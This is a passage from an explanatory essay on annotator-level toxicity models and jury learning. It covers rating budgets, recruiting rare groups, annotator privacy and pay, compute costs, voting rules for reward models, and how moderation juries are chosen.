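The last column calls for caution, because a benchmark of eight comments can't cover the ways people insult each other, and a benchmark of one tweet covers almost nothing. This limit doesn't affect the simulator, which treats all comments as draws from one distribution, so it makes no difference which eight are used. Smaller panels may also have passed the test, since the table shows only the best split. The table supports using large panels when measuring the full distribution, but it doesn't justify testing a safety classifier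 on eight comments.

### Two hundred items or fifty?

A budget of 1,000 ratings could cover 200 comments with five ratings each or 50 comments with twenty each. The next table compares these two options. Its first two rows use the distribution that Pandita and colleagues fitted to the Kumar data, and the other rows use simple probability.

| | 200 comments × 5 raters | 50 comments × 20 raters |
|---|---|---|
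| Margin of error on the overall share of "toxic" ratings | ±4.5 points | ±7.7 points |
| Typical error in the share for one comment | 19 points | 10 points |
| Chance that nobody on the panel objects when 20% of people would | 33% | 1% |
| Chance of a "toxic" majority when only 40% of people would object | 32% | 13% |
| Comments with at least one rater from a group that is 10% of the pool | 41% | 88% |

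Both options yield about 100 ratings from the small group. With five raters per comment, those ratings are spread over about 82 comments, nearly always with one group member on each. With twenty, they fall on 44 comments, with an average of two members on each. Five raters are better for estimating how much toxicity a platform has, but twenty are better for finding out whether a particular comment divides people.

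Twenty raters per comment may be no better than five for choosing between two models. The closest results in *Forest vs Tree* come from simulated toxicity data with a budget of 2,500 ratings. When the models were compared on total variation, the perfect model beat the distorted one in 78% of runs with five raters per comment and 77% with 25. The rate reached 82% only with 100 raters on each of 25 comments. When they were compared on accuracy, the rate fell from 70% with five raters to 56% with 25, although some of the fall must be due to ties, which are more common with few comments.

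The budgets are also underestimates because the simulator treats every rating as if it came from a new person. In practice, one person rates many items, and a strict rater makes all of them look worse. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) resampled real ratings while keeping together batches of comments rated by the same people. On the Kumar data, the smallest successful budget rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings for accuracy and from 500 to 1,000 for mean absolute error. The test is imperfect because each comment had only five real raters, so a simulated panel of twenty had to reuse their ratings.

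Smaller differences between models take even more ratings to detect. When the worse model had 20% of its answers altered instead of 30%, accuracy on DICES-350 could not distinguish the two models even with 50,000 ratings. The error in the predicted distribution could distinguish them with 2,500 ratings, at 100 raters per conversation. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that, for numeric ratings, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in all. A thousand ratings is therefore closer to the minimum for detecting a large difference than to a general standard.

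All these figures are for testing a model, and training one takes far more. The Kumar dataset has about 538,000 ratings. At one minute per rating and a wage of $15 an hour, each rating costs 25 cents, so 1,000 cost $250 and the Kumar ratings would cost about $135,000. Twenty ratings per comment instead of five would raise that to $538,000. (These are wages only, without a contractor's margin.)

### Finding twelve people from a small group

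Non-binary people made up 0.46% of the Kumar sample that Orlikowski and colleagues used. To fill twelve seats from such a group by random recruitment, a developer needs on average

$$\frac{12}{0.0046} \approx 2{,}600$$

recruits. Stopping there would leave a 46% chance of finding fewer than twelve, and reducing that risk to 5% takes about 4,000. If every recruit rates twenty comments, 2,600 people cost $13,000, of which the twelve wanted annotators earn $60. The rest isn't wasted if the dataset needs those ratings anyway. A one-minute screening survey that admits only members of the group would cut the bill to about $710.

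Twelve eligible annotators is also a bare minimum, because all 100 juries would then have the same members and taking the median would give no protection. Gordon and colleagues' interface rejects any group with too few annotators for the resampling and prompts the practitioner to collect more data. Getting a pool of sixty eligible annotators would take about 13,000 random recruits.

Targeted recruitment avoids most of this expense, but it can select the wrong people. If a survey company pays only people who say they belong to the group, some outsiders will lie to get in. If 46 of 10,000 applicants are members and 1% of the others lie, about 100 outsiders would get in. They would make up two thirds of the recruits. Asking about many attributes before revealing which one qualifies removes the incentive to lie. Careless clicks can still let outsiders in, and they can distort a very small group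 in a random survey too.

Recruiting through community organisations solves the impostor problem and creates another, because people who know each other often think alike. If the ratings of $n$ people have a correlation $\rho$ beyond what the whole group shares, they carry as much information about the group as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent members. Twelve people with a correlation of 0.2 count as fewer than four. The annotators whom Chance and colleagues found through networks for AI researchers may have had this problem, and so may any panel from a single charity or campaign group. Using several unrelated sources helps, at the price of more organising.

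### How much each person has to rate

Most public datasets don't control how many ratings each person gives. Belay and colleagues note that annotators in GoEmotions contributed from 3 to about 4,800 each. A model can learn someone's general strictness from a few ratings. In the earlier example, five ratings would give the person's own record 72% of the weight.

Rating habits that vary by subject take more ratings to measure. If a developer wants five ratings per person on each of eight kinds of comment, each annotator has to rate forty comments, so a fixed budget covers fewer people. Ten thousand ratings could come from 500 annotators with 20 each or 100 annotators with 100 each. The second option gives a much better picture of each person, but the expected number of non-binary annotators falls from 2.3 to 0.5. A developer who draws annotators at random needs a bigger budget to get both detailed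 records and enough members of a rare group.

The records also go out of date. People who were 18 to 24 when they took part in a 2021 survey are 23 to 29 in 2026, so those who were 20 or older no longer fit a jury seat reserved for the youngest age group. Annotators' politics and religion can change too, as can the meaning of slang. If 30% of annotators leave each year, a developer can reach only 34% of the original group after three years. The model still predicts ratings for the rest, but the developer can't ask them whether they still agree with those ratings.

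Repeat ratings can show how fast opinions change. Let $r$ be the rate at which people contradict themselves within a few days, which measures slips, and $c$ the rate after a year. If a share $f$ of their settled yes-or-no opinions has reversed, then

$$c = r(1-f) + (1-r)f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{c-r}{1-2r}.$$

With $r = 18\%$ and $c = 25\%$, about 11% of opinions have reversed. Asking 1,000 annotators to repeat twenty ratings a year would cost $5,000 a year at 25 cents per rating. That is cheap compared with collecting a new dataset, but only if the developer has kept in touch with the annotators.

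### Getting by with fewer labels

Few-shot annotator adaptation reduces the number of ratings needed per person. The developer first trains a model on a small core of annotators who have each rated many items, then freezes the shared part and fits only an embedding for each new annotator, using a handful of ratings. With 500 annotators, collecting 100 ratings from each would require 50,000 ratings. Collecting 100 from each of 50 core annotators and ten from each of the other 450 would require 9,500, or 81% fewer.

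The core must be chosen carefully because it determines which differences between people the model can represent. If nobody in the core distinguishes a reclaimed slur from a hostile one, the shared part of the model gets no training signal for that difference, and ten ratings from a new annotator who does distinguish them won't teach it. A developer who picks the core for convenience risks modeling minority annotators in terms of how majority annotators differ from one another.

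Annotator-centric active learning needs fewer labels because it chooses both the next item and the person who should rate it. Ordinary active learning picks items on which the model is unsure and sends them to whoever is available. If three people have already rated a comment 0, a similar fourth person will probably do the same. It is more informative to ask an annotator for whom the model predicts 3 with little confidence, because her answer will either reveal a disagreement or correct the model.

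Having a program choose which annotators to ask only works if many different annotators are available on demand, which is seldom true of a small group. It also makes the collected ratings unrepresentative. If 20% of people object to a comment and the program is four times as likely to ask an objector, half of the collected ratings will be objections. Before calculating a soft label, the developer has to weight each rating in inverse proportion to the chance of asking that person. In this example, each objector's rating would count a quarter as much as anyone else's.

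Clustering annotators, shortening the survey and simulating raters with a language model can also reduce the bill, each with losses of its own.

### What annotators reveal about themselves

Removing names does not make a dataset anonymous. In the Kumar data, most full profiles fit only one person. Someone who knew a colleague's age, education, religion and politics, and knew that she had taken part, could probably find her record and learn her sexual orientation or whether she had been harassed online. Even without those details, anyone who knew which batch of twenty comments a person had rated could narrow the search to five records, because only five people rated each batch.

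Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee against this. It requires that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. A standard way to achieve it is to add random noise. One person can move the average of $n$ ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 by at most $4/n$, so the noise has an average size of

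$$\frac{4}{n\,\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise is 0.004 for an average over 1,000 people, 0.2 for 20 people and 2, or half the rating scale, for two people. If the same 20 people rated 20 comments and the privacy guarantee has to cover all their ratings, the noise on each average grows twentyfold to 4. The noise therefore has little effect on the averages of large groups but obscures the views of rare groups.

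Annotator-level models conflict more deeply with this guarantee because their purpose is to make the output depend on what one person said. Suppose the system would predict "toxic" for a juror with a probability of 10% if it had never seen her ratings. Under $\varepsilon = 1$, her ratings could raise the published probability to at most 27%, even if she had objected to every similar comment. A developer can't publish predictions of her ratings under strong differential privacy and still represent her dissent.

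The practical alternative is to keep the individual records secret, publish only verdicts, and give outside researchers data with wider age bands and fewer attributes. This would mean restricting the juror profiles in jury learning's interface. It would also reduce accountability, since outsiders can't check a jury whose members they can't see.

### Pay and strain

The $15 wage used above is the median in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. Respondents worked a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds also spent at least three hours waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% were paid for that time. Eight unpaid hours on top of the 29 paid ones would reduce the effective wage from $15 an hour to less than $12. Paying for them would raise the labour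 cost of each rating by 28%.

The union's sample may overrepresent dissatisfied workers, and the survey covers data work in general rather than toxicity ratings. Still, 87% of the workers surveyed said they regularly got tasks they had too little training for, and more than half of those with a target time felt it was often too short for accurate work. A majority vote removes many of the resulting errors, but a model of one annotator may learn them as if they reflected her views.

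The method also makes members of targeted groups read far more abuse. Suppose 1,000 comments attack a group that makes up 10% of the annotators. With five random raters per comment, members of the group would together read about 500 of the attacks. If the developer wants ten members to rate each comment, they would together read 10,000, or 200 each if there are 50 members. Limiting each member to 50 attacks would require 200 members. If the group made up only 0.46% of the pool, finding that many through random recruitment would take more than 43,000 recruits.

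People must be free to stop whenever they want, but those who find the comments most painful are likely to leave first, so later ratings may come from people who are more tolerant than the group as a whole. A developer could partly check for this by comparing the early ratings of those who left with those of people who stayed. Only 23% of the surveyed workers had health insurance from their employer, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity describe access to mental health benefits as limited or absent, so a project that asks people to read attacks on themselves should budget for counselling.

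### Checking errors group by group

A developer also needs ratings held out from training to check whether the model predicts some groups' ratings less accurately than others'. The number depends on how small a difference the developer needs to detect. If individual errors average 0.61, as in jury learning, and follow a bell curve, about 900 ratings from a group give its mean absolute error a margin of ±0.03. Ten groups would need 9,000 ratings, which cost $2,250 at 25 cents each, plus recruitment. Ratings by the same person tend to have similar errors, so 900 ratings from 45 people would give a wider margin than 900 from 450 people.

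Missed objections are harder to measure because only comments that the group objects to can be used. If members object to 10% of comments, 900 ratings contain 90 objections. If the model catches half of them, the margin of error on that rate is about plus or minus ten percentage points. Adding comments about the group to the test set gives more objections for the same money, but the developer has to report those results separately from results on ordinary traffic.

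### Computing

Training the early systems cost very little compared with the labels. Gordon and colleagues used one graphics card, an NVIDIA Titan XP. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per model parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in training, and two when the model only runs. By this rule, a language model of roughly 100 million parameters needs about $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations to make two full training passes over about 500,000 ratings of up to 128 tokens, plus eight passes with the language model frozen. At a third of its top speed, the card would finish in about half a day. Renting it at a dollar an hour would cost $13, and a hundred trial runs would cost 1% of the wages for the ratings.

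Training is still cheap with much larger models. One pass over the same ratings with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or three hours on a chip that sustains 300 trillion operations a second. At $3 an hour, that costs $9. Storing a separate full copy of the model for each of the 17,280 annotators would take about 276 terabytes, compared with about 2 megabytes for an embedding of 32 numbers per person.

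Running a large model can cost far more than the labels. Jury learning can encode a comment once and reuse the result for every juror, but a prompt that contains a juror's past ratings needs a separate run for each juror. At 700 tokens per prompt and $0.20 per million tokens, twelve jurors cost about 0.17 cents per comment. At a million comments a day, that is $1,680 a day or $613,000 a year, several times the wage bill for the Kumar ratings. With 100 juries made up of 1,200 different people, the cost would be $168,000 a day. Storing the processed form of each juror's examples would avoid much of the repetition, and so would using a shared model with small annotator embeddings.

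The same choice affects reward models. If a training run scores ten million replies and each of twelve jurors needs a separate pass through the model, the developer has to run 120 million passes. If the jurors share every layer except the last, twelve jurors need only slightly more compute than one.

### When is it worth paying?

One way to save money is to buy many ratings only for items that are both contested and important, and to use cheap majority labels for the rest. Collecting twenty ratings for each of 10,000 comments would take 200,000 ratings. Collecting three for each comment, plus seventeen more for the 15% that look contested, would take 55,500 and reduce total wages from $50,000 to about $13,900.

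Whether the extra ratings are worth the money depends on how the label is used. Going from five ratings to twenty adds $3.75 per comment. If a larger or differently chosen panel changed 13.6% of decisions, the rate in Gordon and colleagues' moderator study, and every change were an improvement, the expense would be justified when a wrong label does more than $28 of harm. If only 60% of the changes were improvements and the rest made things worse, the threshold would be $138. The harm from a wrong label on a single post that few people see may not reach either threshold. The harm could easily reach both in a safety benchmark that a company uses to decide whether to release a chatbot, or in reward data that shapes the chatbot's answers to millions of users.

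A developer can also save money when annotators only have to apply a detailed written policy, because a few well-trained raters and a check for mistakes may be enough.

The plan's weakness is that the developer has to recognise contested items before paying to study them. *Selective Annotation via Data Allocation* (2024) tests a system that sends some items to people and leaves the rest to a model, with people labelling between 10% and 90% of the data. The experiments simulate the people by using the dataset's existing labels. This is reasonable for tasks with one right answer, but it leaves out the disagreement between annotators that matters here.

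Using disagreement among the first few raters as the signal will predictably miss some contested comments, because a small random panel can happen to be unanimous. The table shows how often this happens.

| Share of people who would object | Three raters agree | Five raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% |
| 20% | 52% | 33% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% |

The filter finds most comments that split the public evenly but misses most that only a small group objects to. A developer who followed the rule in this form would spend the money on disagreements within the majority, and the cheap labels would hide the cases that annotator-level methods are meant to preserve.

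Reserving one of the three cheap ratings for a member of the group that the comment targets would reveal disagreement much more often. If the group makes up 10% of the annotators, and 60% of its members but nobody else would object, three random raters disagree about 17% of the time, compared with 64% when one of the three is a group member. However, the developer has to identify the target first, and a program that misses coded insults will send them to an ordinary panel.

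Random checks can catch some of the disputes the filter misses. The developer could pick 300 settled-looking comments at random from all subjects and buy seventeen more ratings for each, at a cost of about $1,300. If none turned out to be contested, the true rate among settled-looking comments would probably be below 1%. If 30 did, around 850 of the 8,500 cheaply labeled comments would be contested, and the developer should widen the filter or buy larger panels for that kind of comment. Even a panel of twenty random raters has about a 12% chance of including no one who shares an objection held by 10% of people, so the checks should include members of the groups most likely to object.

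Storing each cheap rating with a protected annotator number costs almost nothing, and a later model can use these records to find annotators who were repeatedly the only ones to object.

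## Who chooses the jury

Annotator-level models can predict what each person would think of a comment or a chatbot's reply. They can't settle whose opinions should count or how to combine them. A proposal from Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, shows that these are separate decisions. The paper applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into one decision, to chatbot training. It would score a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

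$$\rho(x,y) = W\big(\psi(x,f_1,y),\dots,\psi(x,f_N,y)\big)$$

where $f_1,\dots,f_N$ describe $N$ people, $\psi$ predicts the rating that each of them would give, and $W$ combines the ratings. Whoever picks the $f$'s picks the jury, and whoever picks $W$ picks the voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues would use descriptions that represent everyone the system affects. Given how poorly demographic attributes predict the ratings of new annotators, real people with past ratings would probably make better jurors.

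### Five ways to fill the seats

Developers choose the jury by default, because they recruit the annotators. The best reason to let them keep the choice is that they answer for what their product does. Gordon and colleagues insist that an organisation stays responsible for its classifier's decisions whoever sits on the jury. But a developer also has a commercial interest in the verdicts, and the public doesn't seem keen on company heads making such decisions. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), 3,000 Americans considered who should decide whether online content is harmfully misleading, and they rated the head of a social media company about as legitimate a judge as a coin flip.

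A community has a better claim to choose the jury if the decisions affect only its members. Stanford HAI gives the example of a parents' forum whose moderator wants a jury of twelve with six women, eight parents and people of different races, religions and levels of education. An ordinary crowd of annotators is unlikely to match that. Members could choose the jury by vote or, as Conitzer and colleagues suggest, hand their votes to someone they trust. The main weakness is that only members who have stayed can vote. If abuse has driven most gay users away, the remaining members may choose a jury that sees little wrong with that abuse. An online vote also needs protection against people who register several accounts.

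Letting the affected group choose would avoid this problem. Its members suffer the harm and may recognise attacks that others miss. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adds that practitioners confuse statistical bias with prejudice. An annotator whose ratings are far from the average is statistically biased, but if she knows the context and the others don't, the average may be what reflects prejudice. However, whoever organises the selection still has to decide which associations may nominate jurors for Muslims or for women, and dissenters within the group may be left off the jury. The same paper warns that collecting the opinions of minoritized groups can burden them unduly, especially if they get no better service in return.

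A lottery is the hardest method to rig, and it gives everyone the same chance of serving. Conitzer and colleagues point to research on how to select citizens' assemblies that represent a whole population. But a fair lottery usually gives a small group few seats. If the group is 10% of the public, 28% of random juries of twelve will have no member of it, and about one in 20,000 will have a majority from it. Drawing jurors separately from each group can guarantee representation, but this group's proportional share would be only one seat. A lottery can also seat only people who are willing to serve.

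A fixed rule can reserve more seats, such as four, for whichever group a comment targets. Max-min training also follows a fixed rule, always favouring the group that is doing worst. If a platform publishes its rule before the comments arrive, nobody can adjust the jury to suit a particular case. But someone has to write the rule, and they won't foresee every case, such as a comment that sets two groups against each other.

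Reserved seats also conflict with anonymity, which in social choice theory means that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. Suppose a group that makes up 10% of the annotators gets four of the twelve seats, and the other annotators get the remaining eight. On average, each member of the group then has 4.5 times as much influence as each of the other annotators. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether democratic norms like this one should apply to AI development, and they mention annotators' experience as a possible reason for unequal weights.

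A platform can combine these methods. Jury learning already fills its seats by lottery once someone has set the jury's composition. Users and the groups most often attacked in comments could sensibly negotiate a rule in advance for reserving seats, which a lottery would then fill. The developer would run the system and remain accountable for it.

### What four seats are worth

Suppose the target group gets four of twelve seats and all four jurors want to remove a comment. Under majority rule, they need three more votes to win, so their influence depends on the other eight jurors. If each of the eight has a 10% chance of agreeing with the group, independently of the others, the group wins 4% of the time. At 20% it wins 20% of the time, and at 50% it wins 86% of the time. The group can be sure of winning only if it holds at least seven seats.

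This example uses an invented comment, "Immigrants should be grateful we put up with them." Four of the twelve jurors are immigrants, and the model predicts that they will rate it 3, 3, 2 and 2 on the scale from 0 to 4. It predicts a 1 for another juror and 0 for the remaining seven. A rating of 2 or more counts as a vote to remove the comment. The last column shows what happens if the two immigrants who honestly rate it 3 report a 4 instead.

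| Rule for removing the comment | Honest ratings | Two ratings exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| At least seven votes | 4 votes: stays | 4 votes: stays |
| Average rating above 1 | 0.92: stays | 1.08: removed |
| At least four votes | 4 votes: removed | 4 votes: removed |

Averaging the ratings takes into account how strongly each juror feels. With jury learning's threshold of 1, it also favours jurors who object, because a rating can be three points above the threshold but only one point below it. For example, one juror who gives a 4 balances three who give a 0.

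This makes exaggeration worthwhile. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who thinks a reply deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to each give it 6. If he reports 0, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to what he wanted. If the median were used instead, the result would stay at 6 and he would gain nothing by lying. But for the comment about immigrants, the median is 0 whether the four immigrants give ratings of 2 or 4.

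The jurors in jury learning never rate the comment under review, so jurors who wanted to sway the verdict would have to exaggerate earlier, when they label the training data. If someone gives a 4 to every comment about his group, the model will learn to predict 4s for him. Taking the median of 100 juries does not prevent this if people like him fill the reserved seats, because some of them will sit on every jury.

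The four-vote rule lets the group remove the comment without allies or exaggeration. But it also lets any four other jurors remove a comment that the rest accept. If 30% of people object to a comment, a random jury of twelve would remove it 4% of the time under majority rule and 51% of the time under the four-vote rule. The rule could also hurt the group it is meant to protect. Goyal and colleagues found that outsiders sometimes call a sarcastic comment about prejudice toxic when members of the group don't, so four outsiders could remove a gay user's joke about homophobia.

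Giving every juror a veto would remove even more comments. If each juror has a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless comment, at least one of twelve will object 46% of the time. A better version gives a veto only to the four jurors in reserved seats and requires three of them to agree. It would still remove the comment about immigrants, but it would remove only about one in 2,000 harmless comments if jurors' errors are independent, and more if they aren't.

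Even this version can remove speech that most people accept. If the group is evenly divided over a comment, three or more of its four jurors will object 31% of the time, and the other eight jurors can't overrule them. The group veto is therefore safer for sending a comment to a human moderator than for deleting it automatically.

### The same votes, three different winners

Chatbot training is harder than a yes-or-no decision, because there can be many possible replies. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options:

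| Ranking, best first | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

C wins under Borda count, the rule that pooled reward models follow in theory, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C first, because it has the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the method breaks the cycle by dropping the narrowest result, A's one-vote lead over B, and B wins. Even if everyone agreed on the jury, a developer could still make any of the three options win by choosing the voting rule.

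Whoever chooses the options also influences the result. In another of the paper's examples, 52% of a group prefers a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone then lists the two floors of the Chinese restaurant as separate options, which get 26% each, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Borda count is also vulnerable to near-copies of an option, and a language model often produces several versions of the same answer.

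Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent developers take a majority vote on each pair of replies before they train the reward model. In the ideal case, this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many others they beat in a majority vote. A win with 51% of the vote then counts as much as a win with 99%, so the developer discards the minority's choices before training starts.

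The same survey gives a reason to record who made each choice. Suppose one reply gives everyone 2 units of benefit, while another gives 3 units to half of the people and 1 unit to the other half. The averages are equal, but a rule called Nash welfare, which multiplies people's benefits, ranks the first reply higher because $2 \times 2$ is more than $3 \times 1$. A developer who has only one comparison from each annotator can't apply such a rule, because an even split between two replies could mean either that nobody cares or that two equal camps disagree strongly. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to tell these cases apart, but the developer has to know that the same person made both.

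### Asking the public for principles

Some public-input exercises ask people to choose general principles instead of judging individual replies. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a language model compares replies using a written list of principles. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they had picked the original principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way". Conitzer and colleagues cite the 2023 project Collective Constitutional AI as an example of people choosing the principles collectively.

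A principle covers many more cases than a verdict on one comment, and people can vote on it without reading abuse. But a vote on principles can hide disagreement about cases. Everyone might support "do not demean people" and still disagree about whether a reclaimed slur demeans anyone. Halpern and colleagues note that someone still has to use discretion when principles conflict. In Constitutional AI, much of that discretion passes to the language model that compares replies. A developer could instead send disputed cases to a jury, with the public's principles as the jury's instructions.

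### Juries of real people

In digital juries, which Fan and Zhang proposed in 2020, real users decide moderation cases. They recruited 82 people and put them in groups of six. In one design, each juror voted alone on how toxic a post was and what the platform should do about it. In the other, jurors discussed the case in a chatroom for at least four minutes before voting. For comparison, participants also saw a decision that a platform had made without users, along with the platform's reasons.

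Participants rated the juries above the platform's own process on legitimacy, trust, equality, fairness and care, but not on efficacy. More than half of them (55%) liked the platform's process least of the three. They also saw more care in the jury that deliberated than in the one whose members voted separately. They disagreed about whether a jury's decision should bind the platform or only advise it.

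Fan and Zhang's jurors knew they were recommending an action, whereas the annotators behind a simulated jury only rated toxicity. This difference can change people's answers. In an experiment that Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues describe, annotators were less likely to say that something broke a rule, such as a dress code, than that it had the features the rule prohibits. Some annotators who rate a comment 2 may similarly oppose removing it, but jury learning would still count their ratings towards removal.

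People who only read about digital juries are less enthusiastic. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed Facebook users in the United States a series of posts, each with a randomly chosen decision that they attributed to paid contractors, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. The researchers had expected both panels and juries to seem more legitimate than contractors and algorithms, but participants rated expert panels above both juries and algorithms. Whether participants agreed with a decision affected their ratings more than its stated source did.

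Taking part may therefore explain some of the approval in Fan and Zhang's study, but a simulated jury doesn't let anyone take part. Neither study establishes whether juries treat minorities well, because a survey of all users mostly measures what the majority thinks of a process.

Discussion doesn't seem to make juries inconsistent. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, reconvened the same online juries under new pseudonyms, so that members didn't realise they had worked together before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because of group polarization, which may not help four jurors who start out in the minority.

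Between 2012 and 2014, the Chinese social network Weibo randomly assigned volunteers to user juries, committees that voted on whether reported posts broke its rules. Serving on a committee gave volunteers no say in what the rules were. *The Effects and Non-Effects of Social Sanctions from User Jury-Based Content Moderation* finds that the reported users' offensive language dropped sharply, but only for a short time.

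### Picking a jury for its verdict

Gordon and colleagues warn that a practitioner could deliberately leave out a group whose views matter, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. Their software makes it easier to pick a jury for its verdict by letting a practitioner search for a counterfactual jury or fill a seat with a particular annotator. A platform that wanted lenient moderation could choose six women and six men of several races, pick the most lenient people in each group, and truthfully describe the jury as diverse.

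They also worry that a platform could use its jury to avoid taking a position and then blame the jury for unpopular decisions. The platform would still have chosen who selects the jurors, which comments they judge, and how much weight their verdict gets relative to a moderator's opinion or another program's result. The jury also can't be responsible for comments the platform never sends it.

As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues propose that organisations tell the people affected how they composed the jury. They also suggest a public version of the interface, where anyone could see how other juries would decide. To expose the lenient jury in the example, a platform would need to publish the full criteria for every seat, the number of compositions it tried, and the jury's verdicts on a standard set of comments. Publishing only "six women and six men" would not be enough. The platform could publish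 these details without naming jurors, although very narrow criteria might still identify someone.

Publication would let people object, and Gordon and colleagues compare such objections to a Batson challenge in American courts. The challenge is named after *Batson v. Kentucky*, a 1986 Supreme Court decision that barred prosecutors from removing potential jurors because of their race. The defence first gives evidence that suggests discrimination, the prosecutor must then offer a race-neutral reason, and the judge decides whether the removal was discriminatory.

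The comparison has limits, because jury learning lets practitioners reserve seats by race. A challenge to a platform's jury would need a different test, such as whether the jury leaves out a group that the comments often attack. Someone independent would also need to decide the challenge, since a platform could reject every challenge to its own jury.

Gordon and colleagues proposed both remedies but did not test either. Jury learning has no known live deployment, so users have probably had no such jury to challenge. Weibo has set a partial precedent for publication by making public millions of reported cases, with the decision process and verdict for each. Outsiders can examine the results, but this doesn't test whether publishing a jury's composition would discourage a platform from rigging the jury.

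Openness also does little to stop a community that wants abuse. Jury learning gives influence to whichever minority its user selects, and that minority could be the few annotators who see nothing wrong with racist insults. A forum could publish such a jury, and its members might approve of it. Gordon and colleagues describe their method as a form of procedural justice and don't claim that its results will be fair. To protect the people under attack, someone outside the forum would have to set a limit that no jury could override, such as a law against threats.
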